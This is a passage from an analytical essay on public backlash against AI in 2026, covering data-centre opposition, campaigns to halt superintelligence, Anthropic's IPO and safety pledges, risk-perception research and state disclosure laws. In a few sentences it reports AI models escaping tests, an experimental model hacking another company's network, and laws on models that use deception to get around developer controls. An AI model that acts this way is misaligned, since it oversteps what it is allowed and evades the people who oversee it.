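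It is also unclear how many candidates lost because of AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping them in key races. But most voters cared far more about prices, and a Republican backed by AI money could have lost because it was a bad year for her party. The ballot measures are clearer evidence because no candidate's party affected the results. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 measures.

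Those measures also allow a rough test of Culpepper's theory within a single industry. Companies faced binding moratoria and lost at the polls over data centres, the AI issue that voters cared about most. On model safety, where few voters kept track of the rules, companies got disclosure laws and a voluntary accord. This fits the theory, but data centres also need local permits and new models do not, so companies might have had more trouble with data centres even if voters had cared equally about both.

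### The campaigns for a halt

Some campaigners think that better rules for building superintelligence are not enough, because nobody yet knows how to control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

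The second condition makes public legitimacy part of the demand, so a company that had solved every technical problem would still need the public's consent. But nobody specified how to measure that consent, and a poll question about superintelligence could produce a majority either way.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause training of the most powerful models. Stop AI, a smaller American group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Their demonstrations have usually drawn dozens or hundreds of people, whereas campaigners against data centres held protests across the United States in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. A campaign can succeed with few marchers, as European opposition to GM food did. But supermarkets could drop GM products at little cost, and campaigners for a pause on frontier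 AI have no equivalent to the supermarkets.

Developers have made similar but more conditional statements. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A company can sincerely want this option and still build at full speed until its rivals agree to it, so Anthropic gives up little in the meantime.

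The most ambitious bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The free-market magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

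That objection points to a difficulty in drafting any ban. If the law covers only superintelligence, regulators may not recognise superintelligence until someone has built it. If the law covers the steps towards it, it has to define them by traits that regulators can test for now, and some current models may have those traits. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also be hard to define, because developers already use models to write code and run experiments. Democrats will control that Congress, but a bill would still need many Republican votes or the president's signature.

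### The statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They add that the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

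The charge about pledges has a basis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic removed a core safety commitment in February 2026. The company had promised not to continue developing more dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and people make it against any unilateral restraint, but its weakness is that every developer can use it at once.

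Two months earlier, a departing researcher had accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson answered that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. But being more careful than its rivals would not answer the signatories' complaint that no company racing to build self-improving AI is safe.

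The statement has more than a thousand signatories, but they do not share a policy programme. They include Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to speed up AI. Both can object to what the statement calls "self-serving regulation", but they would replace it with opposite policies.

The statement did not deter investors. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever. Its prospectus had already warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the statement contained little that was new to them.

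The campaign, like the lawsuits over OpenAI's broken promises, could lead other companies to promise less. The signatories could fairly reply that a promise was never worth much if a company can drop it under competition, and that having a false sense of security is worse than having none.

### Attacks on people linked to AI

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in either attack, and PauseAI condemned the one on Altman's home.

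Most research on violence and public support suggests that such attacks harm the cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties near civil rights protests in the 1960s. Peaceful protests raised the Democratic vote share nearby by about two percentage points. Violent ones shifted news coverage from civil rights to crime and pushed white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 election. Eva Anduiza and Jordi Muñoz used a survey that was already under way when street violence broke out in Barcelona, and found that support for a Spanish protest movement fell by about 12 points after the violence.

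There are exceptions. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that voters who lived near the 1992 Los Angeles riots became more willing to fund public schools. In experiments, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical faction can increase support for a moderate one by making it look more reasonable. That effect depends on people telling the factions apart. The public knows little about groups that want to pause AI, and may not distinguish peaceful campaigners from violent ones.

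All of these researchers studied crowds or organised factions rather than lone attackers, and nobody has measured the effects of the April attacks. Americans were about as worried about AI in June as they had been a year earlier, so the attacks did not noticeably reduce public concern. They may have done more damage to the campaigners, because companies and police now have a reason to treat a protest outside an executive's house as a threat.

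### Disclosure or prevention

The state laws address catastrophic risk mainly by requiring disclosure, and each company decides in its own framework what level of danger is acceptable. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic could therefore drop a commitment, as it did in February, without breaking the law.

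The fines are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that amount in November.

Incident reporting is more useful, though its scope is narrow. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls, if the deception points to a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, as one did in July 2026, might meet neither test. The White House accord covers unintended hacking, but nobody can enforce it.

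Disclosure can still help prevent a disaster. Regulators cannot set a sensible limit on a danger they know nothing about, and a legally protected whistleblower may reveal a problem that an auditor would miss. Illinois's audits could be the most valuable of these requirements if the auditors are competent and do not depend on the developers for future work. These laws are a reasonable first step towards controlling catastrophic risk, but they would probably not yet stop a company determined to release a dangerous model.

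The federal government has sometimes acted faster. It restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release in June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter that reported Anthropic's call for an optional pause. But an administration can also choose not to act, so campaigners want rules that do not depend on who is president.

### Is frontier development a real target?

The catastrophe that campaigners fear has not happened, so nobody can say whether the harm is as large as they claim. It is plausible, though. Developers warn of it in documents for investors, and their models have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. Campaigners are right that the danger comes from building more capable models.

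The remedies differ more in their likely effects. An international ban that governments could verify would reduce the risk directly, but it would also delay any benefits of the same models. A ban in one country would do less if developers elsewhere carried on. Directing a statement at Anthropic makes sense if the complaint is misleading advertising, because the company controls its own claims, but is largely symbolic if the main fear is self-improving AI, because Anthropic's rivals would continue without it.

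Backlash stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws in 2025. The backlash and the hacking incidents probably also helped change how developers work, by getting them to promise audits. The state laws have made frontier development slightly more expensive but have not visibly delayed it. They have not pushed it elsewhere either, and a company would gain little by leaving, because New York's law also covers models that developers build outside the state and offer in it.

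## Whether backlash targets real risks or symbolic ones

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence oppose the activity that would cause the harm they fear. Many opponents of data centres worry about AI as well as their town's water, but blocking a data centre can only keep it from using the water and does little about AI. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether public fears of technology are mainly errors or reasonable responses to things that death counts leave out.

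In the cases described so far, opponents were usually right that their target caused at least some of the harm they complained of, but they were more often wrong about the size of that harm. Their targets tended to be symbolic when the officials they could influence had no control over what worried them most.

### Dread, trust and amplification

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate hazards such as X-rays, motorcycles and nuclear power. Two groups of qualities explained much of how risky a hazard seemed. People dreaded hazards they could not control and that might kill many at once. They also feared hazards that were new, invisible or slow to take effect. Nuclear power has all these qualities. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest.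 Experts, whose rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths, ranked it twentieth.

The public fears some risks more than experts do and others less. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) reports that radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power and its waste, but more about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. This is partly because people accept a risk more readily if they trust whoever manages it and benefit from it directly, as when a patient trusts the doctor and wants the X-ray. Similarly, someone can welcome a chatbot but object to the data centre that runs it.

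*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a social explanation for why one accident alarms a whole country while a deadlier hazard attracts little notice, which individual psychology does not explain. Scientists, newspapers, campaign groups and government agencies each select part of the information they receive about a hazard, attach a meaning to it and pass it on, and the alarm can grow or fade at every step. The Three Mile Island accident probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules and reduced the use of nuclear reactors around the world. Smoking and driving without a seat belt caused far more deaths but less concern.

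Experts can themselves distort the public's view of a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide also present in leaded petrol. The public was anxious about contaminated food and water, so the agency focused on those, although it knew petrol fumes were a significant source of exposure. People therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air.

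Social amplification theory is more useful for explaining how alarm spreads than for judging whether the alarm is justified. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* points out that critics have long asked whether "amplification" refers to the coverage of a risk or to the risk itself. Kasperson and colleagues even deny that there is a "true" risk to compare the public's view against. But the three questions used here need an independent estimate of the harm, however uncertain.

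### Love Canal and availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a belief can gain credibility through repetition. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who knows little about chemicals may believe a site is dangerous because the neighbours do. Someone with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Each expression of alarm then makes the belief look better supported, which persuades or silences more people. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

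Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a disused canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978, after alarming newspaper reports, a resident named Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours and eventually took their case to national television. The local health department gave residents test results without explaining them. Studies reporting miscarriages and chromosome damage received wide publicity, but scientists later discredited them. The government relocated more than 900 families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the programme.

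Kuran and Sunstein say that nobody has proved the site posed a significant risk to anyone. The evidence is now less one-sided, because a 2011 state health study found more birth defects than expected among some boys born to former residents. Kuran and Sunstein also concede that such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. True beliefs can spread by the same process, so evidence of a cascade is a reason to check a claim rather than dismiss it.

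### What the sheep farmers knew

Lay people are sometimes right about a risk when experts are wrong. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there. The government had banned sheep sales in June 1986 for what scientists expected to be three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium. In the hills' acid peat, the caesium stayed mobile, so plants kept absorbing it and sheep kept eating the plants. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions six years later.

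The farmers had not spotted the error about the soil, but they knew about sheep. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, farmers warned that animals used to roaming open hills would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. The farmers also had reason to be suspicious, because a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site had contaminated much the same area and the authorities had kept a great deal about it secret.

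Wynne argues that people judge scientific claims partly by the record of the institution making them, which is rational when they cannot check the claims themselves. By the same reasoning, Tucson residents had cause to doubt a developer's figures after officials signed non-disclosure agreements. The argument is weaker where people have no special experience. A farmer may know better than a hydrologist when the well runs low, but living beside a data centre doesn't help anyone predict how quickly AI will replace accountants.

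Some objections do not depend on physical risk. A resident may accept that a data centre is harmless and still resent that it was negotiated in secret, or that investors profit while neighbours put up with the noise. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) argues that sensible law follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgements about risk. That is good advice for dividing a safety budget, because money spent on a frightening but minor hazard could have saved more lives elsewhere. It does not settle who should make a decision or who should bear the burdens.

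The three questions can still test a specific complaint about fairness. For example, non-disclosure agreements do keep residents from learning about a project, and ending them would solve that problem. The complaint that technology companies have too much power is harder to test, because no single building or contract gives them that power.

### The cases compared

The table classifies each backlash by its most common stated complaint. Opponents in every case had several grievances, so the entries for underlying grievances describe many opponents but not all.

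| | Stated complaint | Underlying grievance | Is the harm as large as claimed? | Does the target cause it? | Would the remedy reduce it? | What opponents won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cobre Panamá** | Pollution and an unfair contract | National control of minerals | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Closure, then talks on new terms |
| **German reactors** | Nuclear accidents | Fear of nuclear war, distrust of officials | No, on the record so far | Yes | Yes, but coal did more harm | Closure of every reactor |
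| **DNA research in Cambridge** | Escaped organisms | Human genetic engineering, resentment of Harvard | No, in hindsight | Yes | Yes, through containment | A local safety law |
| **GM food in Europe** | Unsafe food | Corporate control, no benefit to shoppers | No | No good evidence | No | Labels and very little cultivation |
| **Police facial recognition** | Unequal errors and wrongful arrests | Surveillance | Serious, but few known cases | Partly | Yes, if police need other evidence | City bans and Detroit's rule on arrests |
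| **Military AI** | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Distrust of the military and its suppliers | Not yet known | Partly | Hardly, if one supplier withdraws | A clause in OpenAI's contract |
| **Data centres** | Bills, water, noise and pollution | Job losses and the power of AI companies | Depends on the site | Yes | Often | Cancellations, pauses and redesigns |
| **Chatbots and teenagers** | Encouragement of self-harm | Distrust of companies' promises | Unknown | Plausibly, in some cases | Partly | Limits for minors and a California law |
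| **Frontier AI** | Catastrophe | A few companies deciding for everyone | Unknown, but plausible | Yes, if it happens | Yes, if countries can verify a ban | Disclosure laws and promised audits |

Opponents mostly won remedies for their stated complaints and much less for their underlying grievances. Labels on genetically modified food let shoppers know what they were eating but did not reduce the seed companies' power. Panama is a partial exception, because its government now insists on owning the minerals.

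### When people choose the right target

Visible targets attract opposition, but visibility is a poor guide to how much harm something does. For example, a nuclear accident is easier to picture than coal pollution, which kills more people.

Backlash is more likely to address a real risk when there is an identifiable victim and a record that connects the harm to its cause. Robert Williams could show that a false facial recognition match had led to his arrest, so his settlement with Detroit could change the procedure that had failed. The sick children at Love Canal were also identifiable victims, but nobody could establish what had made them ill.

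Measurements are most useful when a harm varies from place to place. The figures for Project Blue show how much water its redesign saved. But such figures are often unavailable. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that estimates of data centres' effects vary greatly because analysts lack access to company data. Residents must then rely on news from other towns. TechSpot cites the writer Andy Masley, who considers most complaints concrete and reasonable but warns that people may assume a problem reported elsewhere will occur in their own community.

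Even good measurements do not reassure people who distrust whoever made them, as at Love Canal, or who object to something the measurements do not cover. For example, safety studies could not win over Europeans who saw no point in GM food.

Local decisions such as council votes and permit hearings give opponents power, and so attract grievances from elsewhere. Merrillville, Indiana, imposed a one-year moratorium to learn from a data centre project next door, according to Fortune (2026). That makes sense for noise and water, which a town can regulate, but a town council has no power over how employers across the country use AI.

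Backlash therefore seems to target real risks most accurately when the officials people can influence also control the cause of the harm. Suffolk County's residents feared they could not escape an accident at Shoreham, and their county controlled its part of the evacuation plan. Nine well-known disputes are too few to prove a general rule, especially since disputes settled quickly and sensibly get little attention.

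### Whether data centre opponents are objecting to AI

In a November 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans, about 40% favoured a data centre in their area and 32% opposed one (Axios, *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, 2026). In a June 2026 poll of 3,200 adults, 65% were opposed and fewer than one in five were in favour (University of Virginia, National Security Institute, *Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026). The June question mentioned AI, which may explain some of the difference.

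Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that belief that data centres raise bills and harm water supplies rose sharply between January and July. Few people can have started living near a data centre in those seven months, and Fortune (2026) cites a Pew survey which found that living near one has little effect on people's opinions, even about energy costs and the environment. The rise looks like a cascade, though some people were probably learning about real costs, such as those of the PJM auctions.

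There is also evidence that people are judging the AI industry as well as the data centres themselves. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It found that people weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the other facilities, but judged data centres by their view of the AI industry. In a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026), 71% opposed a local data centre and 53% a local nuclear plant. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centres a proxy for citizens' feedback on AI.

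Other findings suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 percentage points during 2026, to 61%, while views of AI itself stayed about the same. The essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* quotes one reading of Gallup's data in which at most 41% of the opposition came from concerns related to AI, and only 14% from negative views of AI itself. The essay cautions that people may not know why they are opposed, which is a problem for any survey that asks for reasons. Still, when the National Security Institute asked opponents for their reasons, their most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

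The institute also asked people who did not support a data centre how large a tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Paying every resident of a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million, or about 7% of the price of Project Blue. A rebate does not stop AI from replacing workers, so people who would take it probably care more about the local burden, unless they see the money as insurance against losing their jobs. Answers to hypothetical questions about money are also unreliable.

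The evidence suggests that distrust of AI companies makes people more likely to believe the worst about a data centre, but that they still care about the local complaints.

### A resident who fears for her job

Suppose a bookkeeper thinks AI will take her job. A developer asks her town council to rezone land for a 300-megawatt data centre, and at the hearing she objects to the water it would use.

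Someone who objects to a data centre's water use may well be right if the town is dry and the data centre would use evaporative cooling. Refusing the project would then prevent a real harm. If the developer switches to air cooling, as at Project Blue, most of the objection no longer applies.

Blocking the data centre would do little to protect her job. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and this one would add 1%. If the town blocked it, nobody built a replacement, and total capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, AI companies would reach any given level of capacity about three days later. If the developer moved to the next county, the delay would be close to zero. Blocking it would also cost the town tax revenue that could have paid for retraining.

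A worker who opposes a data centre is making a mistake if she expects this to protect her job, or if the campaign takes up time she could have spent supporting a state law to help workers whom AI replaces. And if her only stated demand is about water, which she cares little about, the developer could meet it and leave her with nothing to bargain with.

Her objection can still be sensible. Nobody has asked her to vote on AI, and attending a hearing takes one evening. Councils generally have to base zoning decisions on land use, so they can consider water but not a bookkeeper's job prospects. One objection, like one vote, changes little, but when voters rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot in November, politicians learned that supporting the industry could lose them votes.

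Politicians may misunderstand the public's message. A governor who hears complaints about water will ask for better cooling. A bookkeeper worried about her job would do best to tell her state legislator about that, and to raise the water problem, if it is real, with the council. Commercial Observer reports that Bernie Sanders made the economic argument openly in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium and cited inequality and the threat to jobs. A national halt would also affect far more of the AI industry than one town's refusal.

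### Why catastrophic risk is hard for backlash to reach

An AI catastrophe has most of the qualities that frightened people in Slovic's studies. It would be new, hard to control and possibly fatal to huge numbers of people. Yet campaigns about it draw far smaller crowds than those about data centres. The availability heuristic suggests one possible reason, since nobody can remember an example. Sunstein (2002) points out in *Probability Neglect* that people who ignore probabilities worry too much about some risks and treat others as nonexistent, even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial.

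Catastrophic risk also gives opponents little to act on. A developer does not need a town's permission to release a model, and the model's danger is not confined to where the company trained it. No one has yet died in such a catastrophe, so no bereaved families can sue. There is also no agreed way to measure how likely one is.

A serious incident could change what the backlash targets, because it would have victims, a location and a record of what went wrong. It would not need to kill many people, as Three Mile Island showed. Officials have already reacted to the hacking incident of July 2026, in which nobody was hurt.

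The public's response would depend on the kind of incident. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, people would probably demand better cybersecurity and tighter controls on users. Those measures might do little about a model that escaped its developer's control. The public can stay focused on the first vivid example. In 1987, years after Love Canal, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites as the country's worst environmental problem, above indoor air pollution and damage to the ozone layer.

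The EPA had begun drafting a law on contaminated sites before Love Canal became national news, so Congress could act quickly once the public demanded it. Campaigners with a workable bill ready would have a similar advantage after an AI disaster. But relying on an incident to prompt action would be reckless, because the first serious loss of control might be too large to learn from.

### Whether symbolic targets do any good

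In 1965 American officials proposed a National Data Center to bring together government records. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* quotes the privacy scholar Arthur Miller, who described such proposals as a "lightning rod for the vague feelings of discontent generated by the computer revolution". The government dropped the plan, and the controversy contributed to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies use personal records wherever they keep them. Opposition to a symbolic target helped produce a law that addressed the wider concern, but the law did not cover private companies, which went on to collect enormous amounts of personal data.

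Some opponents of data centres hope for a similar progression. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that local fights can unite farmers, parents and teenagers in a movement against large technology companies. The alliance crosses party lines. Spotlight PA (2026) quotes Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's research on climate opinion, as saying that conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats on the issue than moderate Republicans were, and that he doubted he had ever seen this before.

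A reply in the same magazine, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut that will not bring AI under democratic control. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) supports the opposition but considers it only a start. It argues that AI companies would rather fight over how fast data centres are built than over how their products should be used in fields such as teaching, medicine and law. Companies can also satisfy the stated complaint without conceding anything else. Gizmodo's *Americans Are Starting to Really Hate Data Centers* reports that Google answered criticism of its water use with water commitments, which could help a dry town but do not address worries about work.

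Exaggerated claims may also discredit accurate ones. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* attributes most of the hostility to "misinformation and social panic". A legislator who discovers that a claim about water is false can use it as an excuse to ignore a sound claim about electricity bills or a warning about a dangerous model. Exaggeration has not visibly hurt the movement so far, since opposition kept rising while critics called it hysterical. It could do more damage among the officials and experts who write rules for frontier models, because campaigners on catastrophic risk need to persuade them that the danger is real.

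Symbolic opposition is most useful when its claims are true and campaigners use the attention it attracts to demand something that would reduce the harm they fear. People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether opposition to data centres meets that standard. Some support it as a way to slow AI down, while *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that companies would build the same capacity abroad instead.

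## How lost legitimacy could change the pace, place and aims of AI development

The effect of a backlash can depend more on its supporters' power than on whether they are right about the danger. The German anti-nuclear movement exaggerated the danger of reactors but still got them shut down, even though they were much safer than the coal plants that replaced them. Germans could vote for parties that would close the reactors, and the operators could not move them abroad. Critics of military AI were right to fear mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they controlled nothing the Pentagon needed and won only a clause in a contract.

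By that standard, a backlash is unlikely to halt frontier AI soon. It will more likely slow data centre construction a little, restrict what companies offer the public, and move some work out of public view. It could also produce rules that make AI safer, if governments apply them to the models companies use internally as well as those they sell.

### What decided the outcomes

Five conditions explain most of the differences between the cases.

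| | Could opponents block it? | Was there a substitute? | Could it move? | Who gained most? | Did the state think it strategic? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cobre Panamá** | Yes, through the government and courts | Copper from other mines | No | The company and the treasury | Only for revenue | Stopped, now in talks |
| **German reactors** | Yes, through elections | Coal, gas and imports | No | Their owners | No | Stopped |
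| **DNA research in Cambridge** | Yes, through the council | Few | Yes | Scientists, later companies | No | Delayed, then changed |
| **GM crops in Europe** | Yes, through a minority of governments | Ordinary crops | Yes | Farmers and seed companies | No | Mostly stopped, partly moved |
| **Police facial recognition** | In some cities | Other vendors and methods | Partly | Police and vendors | Partly | Stopped in some cities |
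| **Military AI** | No | Other suppliers | Yes, between companies | The military and its suppliers | Yes | Moved |
| **Data centres** | Often | Other sites | Yes, before construction | Developers and some local treasuries | Yes | Delayed, changed or moved |
| **Chatbots and teenagers** | No, but families could sue | Other chatbots | Yes, between apps | Users and companies | No | Changed |
| **Frontier models** | No | Older models | Partly | Users, companies and investors | Yes | Slightly changed |

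Backlash rarely stopped an activity unless a government, council or court had the power to refuse it. Character.AI, which ended open-ended chat for minors, and the supermarkets that dropped GM food are exceptions, because they gave up a product to protect the rest of their business. The power to refuse was not always enough, either. The Cambridge council could have banned the DNA experiments but chose to allow them. Tucson could withhold its water from Project Blue but had no control over the project's electricity.

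A veto is most effective against something that cannot move, such as an ore body or a working reactor. Voters also lose less by using one when they have a substitute and gain little from the activity themselves. European shoppers, for example, gave up GM soya without noticing. But an industry is also helped when the benefits go mostly to a few companies, because a few companies with a lot to lose will organise more readily than millions of people who each lose a little.

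A state's interest in a technology can outweigh public opposition to it. After Three Mile Island, the United States went more than thirty years without permitting a new civilian reactor, while the US Navy commissioned dozens of nuclear-powered submarines. Public opposition to civilian nuclear power did not stop the naval program, though the comparison isn't exact because the Navy did not have to sell electricity at a profit or get a county's help with an evacuation plan.

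These conditions tend to occur together, and there are too few cases to say how much each one matters.

### Where frontier AI differs from older industries

Frontier AI resembles different industries at different stages. Building a data centre is like opening a mine, since the developer needs land, power and often water in one place, and neighbours may have some control over these resources. Developing a model is more like the research in Cambridge, because a fairly small number of specialists could do it wherever they had the equipment. Selling AI differs from selling GM food, because half of American adults already use chatbots and would miss them.

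The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is that a trained model is a file, so a company that loses one data centre can run the same model in another. Closing a reactor ends the risk of a meltdown there. Opponents of AI also have less time to act, because a reactor took most of a decade to build, whereas xAI had its first Memphis supercomputer running within about four months.

Governments have one means of control over AI that they lacked over biotechnology. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China, to varying degrees, since 2022. A national government that wanted to slow AI could, unlike a town council, limit the supply of chips.

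### What Anthropic told investors

AI companies have reason to play down opposition in public, but securities law gives them reason to disclose it to investors. Before a company sells shares in the United States, it must file a prospectus describing the main risks, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, therefore gives some idea of how seriously a frontier developer takes the risk of a backlash.

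Anthropic listed as a risk the growing organised opposition to data centres, which could target projects linked to the company, according to a press account cited by Tiarsmith (2026) in *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk*. It also told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company expects that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

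A risk's inclusion on this list proves little by itself. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and lawyers include them freely because leaving one out is more dangerous. Investors' questions are better evidence. Citing CNBC, the Chinese financial journalist 杨 reports in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* that investors at preliminary meetings in August repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, about competition, pressure on margins from open-source models, and the possible effects of slower data centre construction.

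Investors still bought more than $81 billion of shares in November, whereas First Quantum's shares fell 31% in a day when a commission recommended closing its mine. Shareholders seem to think opposition to AI might slow a company's growth, but they would probably react very differently to an official decision that stopped that growth.

### Slower growth of computing capacity

Opponents can slow AI in general by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, thinks local officials pose "more immediate threats" to the data centre boom than Washington does, through moratoria, environmental reviews and delays in connecting to the grid.

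Anthropic is exposed to those threats even where it builds nothing itself. If a county turns down an Amazon data centre, Anthropic may have to wait for computing capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while press estimates cited by Tiarsmith start at about $600 billion. Around $450 billion of these commitments are mostly non-cancellable cloud agreements, including $111 billion with Alphabet and $110 billion with Amazon.

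But to slow frontier AI by much, opponents would have to block a quarter or more of new capacity every year, and they are nowhere near doing that. A shortage of computing power could also harm safety work, because a company would have to divide what it had between training, customers and research. Even without a shortage caused by protests, OpenAI failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them.

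Early signs of a real slowdown would be developers canceling more projects than they postpone, or national governments adopting moratoria. Developers might also ration access to their models because they can't find sites. But a fall in revenue or investment would produce some of the same signs, and people could wrongly credit protesters with the slowdown, as many do with the slowdown in American reactor construction.

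### Restricted products and stronger internal models

Families can sue over a chatbot their child used, and customers can cancel a subscription, but these actions give the public little influence over a model that never leaves the company. A developer under pressure could therefore release weaker or more restricted products while its own staff used the strongest models for research.

Companies already depend heavily on using their own models internally. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, restricting public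 products would not remove the company's strongest reason for building better models.

Many laws make it easier to keep AI development and use internal. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The EU's AI Act exempts much research and testing before a product reaches the market. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

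Competition limits how long a company can keep its best model private, because it would lose customers to developers that released theirs. The revenue at stake is large; Anthropic's was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Private models would therefore probably be months rather than years ahead of public ones, unless several companies held back together. Early signs that companies were holding models back would be a growing delay between training and release, and more models available only to selected customers.

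If a backlash led developers to keep experimental models private, catastrophic risk could be higher than with no backlash. Keeping them private would reduce misuse by customers, but fewer outsiders could test them. Models can also do harm without being released, as when an experimental OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A move to military, foreign or less open developers

Work that loses public support can continue at a company that cares less about that support, or in another country. Palantir took over much of Google's role in Project Maven, and BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. Data center developers who could not build in Singapore went to Johor. In each case the buyer or owner still wanted the work done, and opponents had no power where it moved.

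Frontier AI could follow any of these routes. Moving abroad is hard because a developer needs a lot of electricity, staff willing to relocate, and scarce chips whose export the American government can restrict. Moving into military work is easier because a buyer already exists and secrecy keeps most voters from knowing enough to object. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing.

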